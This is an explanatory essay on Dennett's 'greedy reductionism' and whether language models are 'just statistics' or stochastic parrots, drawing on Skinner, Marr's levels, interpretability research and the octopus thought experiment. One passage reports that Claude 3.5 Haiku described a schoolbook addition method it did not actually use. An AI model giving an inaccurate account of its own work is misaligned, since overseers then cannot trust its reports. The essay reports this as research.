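# Dennett's "greedy reductionism" and the claim that language models are "just statistics"

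## What Dennett meant by greedy reductionism

Greedy reductionism is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explanations that move too quickly from the foundations of nature to its complicated products, skipping the levels in between and so misdescribing what they set out to explain. He introduced it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), a book about natural selection and its implications for biology, mind and culture. Dennett supported reductionism in general, which explains a thing by its parts, or by a more basic science, and by how these work together. Critics now make a similar complaint about the claim that large language models, the text-trained neural networks at the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are "just statistics", though most of them do not use Dennett's term. An older name for the same complaint is "nothing-buttery", after sentences of the form "the brain is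 nothing but a machine".

### Bland, preposterous and greedy

Dennett observes on page 80 that people mostly use "reductionism" as an insult, and that it has no fixed meaning. He distinguishes a bland reading from a preposterous one. On the bland reading, the sciences fit together. Societies consist of people, people are mammals, mammals consist of molecules, and nothing at a higher level breaks the laws of the lower ones. Supreme Court Justices are subject to gravity just as avalanches are. On the preposterous reading, the reductionist wants to replace the vocabulary and laws of the higher sciences with those of the lower. Dennett parodies this with an imagined essay called "A Comparison of Keats and Shelley from the Molecular Point of View". Probably nobody believes the preposterous version and everybody should believe the bland one, so he thinks the bare charge of reductionism is too vague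 to deserve an answer.

Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, hold that Dennett's philosophy needs only the bland version of reductionism, which says that the sciences describe one world and leaves open whether one theory follows from another. Dennett sounds a little more enthusiastic, since he calls the unification of the sciences possible and desirable. But they are right that he did not expect anyone to translate the higher sciences wholesale into the lower ones.

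Dennett still needed a name for a mistake that people really do make, and he credits two others who had felt the same need. The zoologist Richard Dawkins accepted "hierarchical" reductionism but rejected the "precipice" kind, and the physicist Steven Weinberg distinguished compromising from uncompromising reductionism. Dennett's own version depends on two images of lifting design, meaning the organised complexity of an eye or a brain. A skyhook is a miraculous source of design that no simpler process could have produced. A crane is a mechanism that simpler processes did produce and that then speeds up further design. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book for the New York Review of Books in 1995, cautioned that cranes do not arise because they will be useful later, since natural selection has no foresight.

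Dennett's most fully worked example, on pages 77 to 80, is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. The example starts with a population whose members are born with differently wired brains. One wiring produces a very useful behaviour, a "Good Trick", and all the others, however close to the good one, are about equally mediocre. If wiring never changes during life, selection can hardly find the good design, because a near miss gives no advantage and the few animals born with the good wiring have trouble passing it on. But if animals can rewire themselves a little by blind trial, and stop when they stumble on the Good Trick, one that starts two changes away will tend to get there before one that starts ten changes away, and will tend to leave more offspring. Over the generations, selection moves the inborn wiring toward the design that individuals had been finding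 by learning.

The Baldwin effect involves no foresight and no inheritance of acquired traits, yet it lets a species that learns evolve faster than one that does not. Dennett comments that Baldwin, who wanted to secure a role for mind in steering evolution, had hoped for a skyhook but discovered a crane.

On page 82, Dennett writes that good reductionists expect to explain everything without skyhooks, while greedy reductionists expect to do it without cranes. He adds that scientists and philosophers make the greedy mistake when they hurry to fasten everything straight to the foundation and try to skip "whole layers or levels of theory."

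These two formulations are close but arguably not the same. Cranes are the mechanisms that built a system, so they are part of its history. A level of explanation is a vocabulary for describing and predicting the system, such as in terms of its task, its algorithm or its physical parts. Dennett doesn't separate the two, which is usually harmless because a mechanism like learning is a crane and also needs its own vocabulary.

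### The condition, and a test

Short definitions of greedy reductionism tend to mention only the skipping of levels and leave out a condition that Dennett attaches in the same passage. He condemns skipping levels only where it leads to "falsification of the phenomena". He considers the wish for one simple theory of everything innocent, and also the contrary wish for something that no theory could ever explain. He objects to "zealous misrepresentation, in either direction", so his criticism applies as much to someone who exaggerates a phenomenon to keep it out of the reach of science as to someone who oversimplifies it.

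The condition matters because nearly every useful explanation leaves something out. A physicist can ignore biology, psychology and constitutional law when calculating how fast a Justice would fall from the courthouse roof, and still get the right answer. The physicist would go wrong by explaining the court's rulings in terms of entropy fluctuations, as another of Dennett's joke titles does, or by claiming that there are no rulings, only particles.

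Dennett also distinguishes two fears about reductionism. One is that a scientific explanation of minds and meanings will make them disappear. He thinks this fear is unsound, because a proper reduction removes the mystery but not the thing being explained. The other, which he calls more reasonable, is that greedy reasoning will lead people to deny "real levels, real complexities, real phenomena".

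Dennett does not offer a test for greed, but his wording implies one. Anyone who calls an explanation greedy needs to show that it skips a real level and that skipping this level misdescribes the thing being explained. Evidence that a level is real would be that descriptions in its vocabulary predict what the system does, preferably in cases that nobody used to develop those descriptions. Evidence of misdescription would be a false claim, either a wrong prediction or a denial of something that exists. An account does not misdescribe something merely by being incomplete.

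In a simple application that Maynard Smith mentions in his review, Dennett accuses human sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by natural selection, of tying what people do too directly to their genes. It skips the level of culture, where ideas pass from one mind to another and change behaviour. If people in many societies behave alike, a researcher who leaves out culture and intelligence can wrongly infer a genetic cause, when people may only be doing what any intelligent being would do in their place.

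### Skinner and the Tower of Generate-and-Test

Dennett's fullest example of greedy reductionism is the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the leading figure of behaviourism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourism in its complete form includes the claims that psychology is the science of behaviour, not of an inner mind, and that the sources of behaviour are in the environment. Skinner's central mechanism was operant conditioning, in which an animal more often repeats behaviours that have had good consequences. Skinner compared this to natural selection, with consequences selecting behaviours much as they select organisms. Dennett thought the comparison was sound but that Skinner was greedy in how widely he applied the mechanism. On page 395, Dennett describes him as holding that this one process could account for all learning and all mentality, in people as well as pigeons.

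Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test (pages 373 to 378) helps show what this leaves out. Each floor is a way of producing candidates and eliminating the bad ones. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have fixed behaviour, and selection tests the whole organism. Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat the ones that succeed, which works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out actions in an inner model of their surroundings and reject the bad ones before acting. As Popper put it, this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have made, above all words, to think up and test better actions.

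The Popperian floor of Dennett's tower is the one that counts against Skinner. A Popperian creature's inner model helps only if it carries information about the outer world, and Dennett insists that the model be what he calls a crane, with a nonmiraculous account of how that information got in and how it has its effect. The model makes the creature's first move in a new situation better than chance, whereas a merely Skinnerian creature can get its first move right only by luck. Dennett reports that Skinner's followers never proved that pigeons lack this ability, and that research on animals from octopuses to mammals suggests that pure trial-and-error learners, if there are any, are simple invertebrates. The charge of greedy reductionism therefore holds on both counts, since Skinner's account skips the inner model and its contents and so gets the first move wrong.

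Godfrey-Smith (2018) criticizes the tower in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. He adds "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another without any trial and error, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. In the survey he relies on, all the animals that learn by trial and error can also learn this way, so part of the tower's order survives. But trial-and-error learning probably evolved several times, and specialists find the two kinds of learning hard to tell apart in the laboratory. These findings are a problem for a neat ordering, but they don't support the claim that operant conditioning is enough; if anything, Humean learning is a further mechanism to account for.

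Skinner would have rejected the verdict. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) listed twenty common claims about behaviourism that he thought were wrong, including that it is reductionistic and oversimplified and that it makes no attempt to account for cognitive processes. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 14*, he insists that behaviourism "does not reduce thought processes to behavior". In his view, it analyses behaviour that people used to explain by inventing thought processes.

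Skinner clearly stated the case for skipping a level, which he attributed to the "methodological" behaviourists from whom he distinguished himself. Suppose a child goes without food, feels hungry and eats. On their view, if every link in this chain is lawful, the psychologist can explain the eating by the missed meals and leave out the feeling. Skinner saw that this raises the awkward question of whether the middle stage really contributes nothing. Leaving it out probably loses little in explaining hunger, but it loses a good deal in explaining a Popperian creature, which compares its options at that stage. Two animals with the same history of rewards may act differently if only one of them can preview the results of its actions.

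Ramos, Teixeira and Barbosa (2020), in *Skinner*, reviewed Skinner's theoretical writings and concluded that he opposed both oversimplification and reducing psychology to neuroscience. The only "reductionism" they found him to accept was the thesis that behaviour has its own laws. He wanted scientists to study behaviour at its own level, not as a by-product of neurons. But his sincere dislike of oversimplifying does not answer Dennett's charge, which was that he used one mechanism to explain what requires many, not that he reduced psychology to neurology.

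Dennett was still fairly kind about Skinner's idea. He proposed answering it with "Nice try," without sarcasm, because it had inspired half a century of experiments. He also thought the two sides had misunderstood each other. When critics said the mind was more complicated, Skinner's camp suspected them of wanting skyhooks, while the best of the critics were only asking for more cranes. On the same page, Dennett called early artificial intelligence research, which tried to capture thinking in explicit rules, another brand of greedy reductionism. He thought its repeated failures were what really convinced psychologists of how complex the mind is.

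### Gould's objection

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Dennett had criticised at length in the book, called the choice between cranes and skyhooks "a rhetorical stick for beating pluralists into line". Gould (1997), in *Darwinian Fundamentalism*, argued that Dennett makes his readers either accept natural selection as the one basic crane, with every other mechanism assisting it, or believe in skyhooks. Gould wanted several basic cranes. His candidates, none of them miraculous, included neutral evolution (in which changes in DNA spread without being useful) and the limits that embryonic development sets on the forms a body can take.

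Dennett answered in a letter to the New York Review of Books that August. He called the doctrine Gould attacked a caricature and pointed out that he had allowed for other causes, such as comets, which may matter most in particular cases. Gould replied that Dennett had not answered his critique of the metaphors, which is true of that letter.

There was a better answer, though. In a comment in Edge's *Stephen Jay Gould*, Dennett describes his view as reductionist only in denying miracles, and cranes as nonmiraculous, local lifting devices. That description allows any number of basic cranes. It leaves open whether neutral evolution lifts anything, and Gould himself granted that he knew of no mechanism except natural selection with the proven power to build such workable structures.

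One weakness of the label, as the exchange shows, is that anyone can use it. Gould was in effect accusing Dennett of relying on too few mechanisms. Dennett anticipated this on page 394, where he admits that one theorist's healthy optimism is another theorist's "unseemly greed". The accusation is convincing only when the accuser can identify the missing mechanism or level and show what goes wrong without it.

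### How a language model learns, and three levels for describing it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and sends the output to the next layer. A large language model has billions of these weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

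The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its basic task is next-token prediction: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$

Given "To be or not to", for example, the model might put the highest probability on "be".

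In pretraining, the first stage, a program compares each prediction with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes get large penalties. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the end of the text and predicting again. A base model is good at continuing any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

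Post-training is further training toward goals such as helpful or correct answers. As Millière and Buckner describe it, developers first train the base model on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it using answers that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model still produces one token at a time, but post-training uses a different standard to reward one token over another.

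*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes these models using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr's computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. His algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach its answer, and his implementation level covers how those steps are physically carried out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Its task is addition, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the order of the groceries doesn't change the bill. That explanation holds whether the machine adds in decimal or in binary, and either method could run on gears or on chips.

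Ku and colleagues place a language model's next-token prediction at the level of the task, and its artificial neurons and weights at the level of implementation. The middle level contains whatever representations and procedures the network uses to make its predictions. Marr's levels do not match Dennett's layers of theory exactly, because next-token prediction is at the top of Marr's scheme and not at the foundation, but an explanation can skip the middle level from either end. Engineers chose the task, and anyone with access to the model can read its weights, but nobody wrote the algorithm at the middle level. It came out of training, and researchers have to discover it by experiment. If "just statistics" skips a real level in these systems, the algorithm is the first place to look for it.

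## The claim that language models only predict the next token

People who call a language model "just" something usually say it is just matrix multiplication or just next-token prediction. The first description covers the model's arithmetic and the second covers its task, but both leave out the algorithm that the arithmetic carries out to perform the task.

### Two meanings of "just"

"Just matrix multiplication" describes a language model at the level of its physical realisation. The description is more or less true, since running a model means multiplying large arrays of numbers, with a few other simple operations in between. But the same is true of a network that forecasts the weather, so the description doesn't explain why this one writes English. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) use it to challenge the claim that models only predict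 the next token. They ask why someone who wants the lowest-level description should stop at tokens and not call the model a number cruncher. They answer that training tuned the numbers to predict tokens, so that task belongs in the description. Anyone who accepts this answer has accepted that the lowest-level description isn't automatically the best one, and now has to explain why tokens are the right place to stop.

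The claim that language models only predict the next token is harder to dismiss because it describes the objective that engineers set in pretraining, not the model's low-level operations. It substitutes that objective for the mechanism, much as Skinner substituted conditioning for the mind. Both explanations describe a simple process that strengthens whatever has worked, instead of describing what that process has built.

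The parallel with Skinner fails when applied to the learning process. Skinner was greedy about how animals learn, since conditioning is only one of the ways they do it. The claim about pretraining is correct, because one simple rule sets all the weights and no second kind of learning is left out. (Post-training changes the goal but adjusts the same weights.) Dennett did not separate cranes from levels of explanation, but the difference matters here. A defender of "just" can be right about the crane, pretraining, and still leave out the level of explanation that covers what the finished network computes.

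### Play-Doh, baseball and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues first argue that a thing's function can change if people develop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and adapting it with colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the basic formula for that purpose, so on this account it is still just a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because post-training optimises them for answering questions and giving advice.

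This is a reasonable argument about what a chatbot is for, but it has little to do with how one works. It also depends entirely on post-training. By that reasoning, a base model that people happened to use for writing stories would be like WD-40, and so "just" a next-token predictor, however complex its algorithm.

Their other argument is that token prediction can't explain why two language models have different abilities, because both predict tokens. A model trained to answer questions about baseball would be good at naming the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, while the reverse would be true of a model trained to give baking advice. A defender of "just statistics" can easily reply that the two models learned from different text. That seems right but incomplete. The objective and the data together explain which questions each model can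 answer, but not how either model gets from a question to its answer.

To show what the "just" view leaves out, Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that genes alone are the units of selection. They name Dennett as one of its popularisers and cite *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the book that introduced the term "greedy reductionism". The paper doesn't use the term, but it treats the gene's-eye view as a case of reduction taken too far. Some genetic elements spread by copying themselves at the expense of their genome, they object, and a biologist who tracks only genes will miss the selection that holds the genome together. They borrow the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, such as organisms, whose success determines which replicators spread. Token-by-token prediction explains how a sentence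 is assembled, they argue, but the model must also have learned how words fit together in sentences and paragraphs.

They add that reinforcement learning and natural selection are formally alike, since a successful response becomes more likely just as a successful type gains a larger share of a population. The comparison fits post-training better than pretraining, which corrects a whole set of probabilities at once without needing a random choice to succeed first. The analogy can only suggest that there is a level of explanation worth looking for.

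Grzankowski and colleagues also explain why the label matters outside philosophy. If everyone were convinced that AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame them for biased outputs. They would look like "a very clever gimmick". This point concerns what the label leads people to expect and doesn't show that it is false. But even if the label were true, people would be wrong to feel reassured by it. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that when software runs a model's output as commands and feeds back the results, next-token prediction can amount to choosing actions. One of his examples is GeneGPT, a model connected to genomics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

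### Confusing the objective with the system

Grzankowski and colleagues' main example of a "just" theorist is the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, but he turned out not to be one. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) denied that a bare model has any real knowledge, on the grounds that sequence prediction is fundamentally all it does. On his account, someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. Shanahan (2024) regretted the wording in a reply, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He would also have preferred to say that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. He was writing about how words are used, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and had never meant "just" as a claim about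 what models ultimately are. He thinks the word "belief" fits a bare model badly, but fits better as developers add conversation, vision, tools and perhaps a body.

The reductionist reading needs an extra step, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The step is to conclude from the fact that pretraining minimises next-token prediction error that models only predict tokens, and therefore cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. They object that this ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more serious, because it would still be a mistake without post-training.

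Scott Alexander makes the second point at more length in his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He wrote it partly in response to blog commenters who objected that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. He answers that this confuses levels of optimisation, because next-token prediction shaped the network but is not what the network computes. Similarly, evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about either, and a monk can use a brain that evolved for reproduction to take a vow of celibacy.

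Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, since evolution corresponds better to the companies that design the models. He prefers to compare the training objective to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. He concludes that people are next-token predictors on the same levels as AI systems are. That conclusion is weaker than the rest of the essay, because predictive coding is a theory about brains, whereas engineers built next-token prediction. But he doesn't need it, because the example of evolution is enough to show that an objective and its product can be very different.

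### The best case for "just"

Defenders of the deflationary view have a better argument than the redescription fallacy, and Shanahan's first paper contains most of it. He notes that post-training still leaves a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only "slightly perturbed". He also considers whether training may have discovered internal mechanisms that deserve a description in terms of knowledge or belief. He replies that any such mechanisms serve to model which words follow which, and that the bare model cannot check its words against anything outside the text.

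In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) add an explanation of why the output looks so much like thought. People wrote the training texts, and those texts encode reasoning, so a good enough model of them will produce text that looks like reasoning. A defender of the next-token claim can therefore accept that the network contains any mechanism at all and still maintain that the network as a whole is a model of text.

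The trouble is that "predicts the next token" then excludes almost nothing. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$

Any source of text can be described by the probabilities of its next token, including a mathematician typing out a proof. Predicting her perfectly would mean getting her proofs right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a result that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. This shows what some predictor could do, and a trained model may fall well short of it. Still, it means we can't rule out that a model performs a computation merely because it outputs next-token probabilities.

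Shanahan's description of post-training as a slight perturbation is also doubtful. Lin argues that post-training adds new regularities to the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and produces a different policy. When post-training rewards correct answers, it is hard to say which body of human text the model is supposed to model.

Floridi and colleagues may well be right about where the appearance of reasoning comes from. But people also learn to reason partly from other people's examples, and where an ability came from doesn't settle what it is. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) use "Justaism" for dismissals that call models "just" something simple without specifying which critical capacity is missing. If a critic does specify one, researchers can look for it.

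### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic, their employer, released in October 2024. Individual units in such a network are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the activity of many of those units using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method.

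A diagram of this kind is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. They labelled groups of features in advance, then suppressed or boosted a group and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, though Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

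They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Its features respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and they activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if from a memorised addition table.

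The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got that answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

The last-digit features were also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting from 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again involves adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A description worked out on plain sums had correctly predicted the model's behavior on a citation, which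 is the sort of evidence that the test for greedy reductionism requires.

The phrase "next-token prediction" would apply equally well to a model that added using a rough estimate and a memorised table, the schoolbook method, or a stored list of answers, though these methods would fail in different ways. A sceptic could fairly say that the estimate and the table, which are certainly not how a child learns to add, are just what "statistics" would lead one to expect.

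### Planning a rhyme

The rhyming experiment is more directly relevant to whether the model plans beyond the next token. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

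The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line by promoting "like", which sets up the comparison at the end. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they then forced either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, intervening on these features worked only at the line break.

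*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows how training on the next token can produce this, even though "rabbit" is little help in predicting "His". A model processing a later token can draw on what it computed at earlier ones, so the penalty for a bad prediction at the end of a line also adjusts the computations at the beginning. The researchers call this pre-caching. In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. Detecting an "A" in the random half is therefore essential, but only for predicting tokens in the second half. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, their small models could not learn the task. "Next-token prediction" is thus a slightly misleading name even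 for the training, because the penalty for one token also improves computations made many tokens earlier. Pre-caching would explain Claude's poems well, but the researchers did not test it on them.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The replacement model is imperfect, and it takes as given the attention patterns by which the original moves information between tokens. They found planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some of the plans. They offer their cases as existence proofs, which are enough to refute a claim that a model *only* ever considers the next word. The cases don't show how often this model plans, or whether other models plan in the same way.

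### "It only predicts tokens, so it cannot reason"

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many *n* for which some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

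Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system, whereas the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no outside program to guide its search.

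A model of this kind still writes its proof one token at a time, so it does predict tokens. But it also reasons, at least if reasoning means constructing a long argument in which every step has to be valid. The model can't have copied the answer, since nobody had found it in nearly eighty years. Someone could reserve the word "reasoning" for something else, but would then have to say what the model lacks.

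We can tell much less from the proof about how the model found it. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, and their comments in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) vary a good deal. Timothy Gowers writes that, before seeing the solution, he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened. Thomas Bloom credits great patience and knowledge of a vast range of existing techniques. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and thinks it shows "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood notes that one success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong, and that closely related ideas were already in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific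 American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

Pure luck has since become a less likely explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, independently arrived at the same central approach. It took 15 rounds of exploration, in which an outside program carried partial results and failed attempts forward, so the credit belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

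The chain of thought is better evidence of the model's method than the finished proof. Shankar saw the model run quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly attempts at a counterexample, and then work methodically once it had reached the crucial one. A model reads its chain of thought back and builds on it, unlike the explanation about carrying the 1, which came after the answer. But Gowers suspects that a lot more thinking may go on behind each written step, and the addition experiment is a good reason not to take a model's account of its own method at face value. Investigating those hidden steps would require interventions like the ones on the rhyming couplet, and neither OpenAI nor the mathematicians report any.

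## The claim that language models are stochastic parrots

People who call a language model a stochastic parrot claim that it predicts tokens, but they also name a capacity they think the finished model lacks and give a reason why its training could never have supplied it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff's complaint therefore does not apply to them, since it is that people who call models "just" something never specify the missing capacity.

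### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from internet text. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to meaning.

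"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that readers supply the coherence they see in a language model's output. People who talk to each other have something to convey and keep track of what the other person believes. Readers imagine such an author even when they know nothing about who wrote the text. But the paper argues that a model's text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

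"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises a largely practical worry. In one of its examples, machine translation turned a Palestinian man's Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police took the translation for what he had meant and arrested him.

The paper thus denies that models have access to meaning, communicative intent (which includes thinking about the reader), or a model of the world. Refuting each denial would take a different kind of evidence or argument.

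### The octopus

The argument about meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation

$M \subseteq E \times I$

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents. The relation consists of pairs (*e*, *i*), each an expression and an intent that someone can use it to evoke. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system that has only ever seen the *e*'s, they argue, does not have enough information to learn which *i*'s go with them.

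In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has never encountered coconuts or rope, so it replies with something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus doesn't understand what she is talking about.

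Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice about both bears and catapults, so the story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what machines would be able to say.

The argument may still be right, because Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only to predict strings. They accepted that photographs, interaction or data that marks how texts relate in meaning could teach a system some meaning. Current chatbots have had post-training on human judgments, and many also learn from images, so they arguably fall outside the argument, in which case the octopus thought experiment doesn't show that they are parrots.

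One step in the argument does look greedy. Bender and Koller consider whether the octopus could keep up its pretence if it had enough messages to study. They answer that people always have new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. Earlier they had let the octopus generalise across words that appear in similar contexts, but here they seem to assume that without meaning it could only memorise responses. A network that has learned a procedure, like Claude's two-path method for adding, can handle cases it hasn't memorised.

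### Meaning

The denial of meaning doesn't depend on that step, and good performance does little to refute it. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that they would then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

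Their critics therefore tend to offer a different theory of meaning. One reply draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name refers to a thing through a chain of uses going back to an original naming, so people can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. The people who wrote the training text belonged to such chains, so a model that picks up their words may inherit the references. But, as Millière and Buckner explain, Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. The philosopher Jessica Pepp drops this requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on.

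This reply leaves much of the parrot comparison intact. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, then a real parrot that has learned to say "Aristotle" may also be referring to Aristotle. The theory implies that the model's output is meaningful but leaves open whether the model understands it.

The other reply is that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though they don't refer to any clear object. Text contains plenty of evidence about how such concepts relate, so a model could learn them from text alone. But if meaning depends on the whole network of relations, a change anywhere threatens to change every meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, whose version of the theory they build on, also wanted the network to connect perception with action,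 and a text-only model has neither in any obvious sense.

Bender and Koller had already rejected something like this. They grant that networks learn which words are similar, but they call similarity a weak reflection of meaning because it doesn't connect words to the world. They also deny that "meaning is use", the slogan often attributed to Wittgenstein, counts in the models' favour. They take "use" to mean what people do with language in the world, and they regard the distribution of words in a body of text as only a trace of that use.

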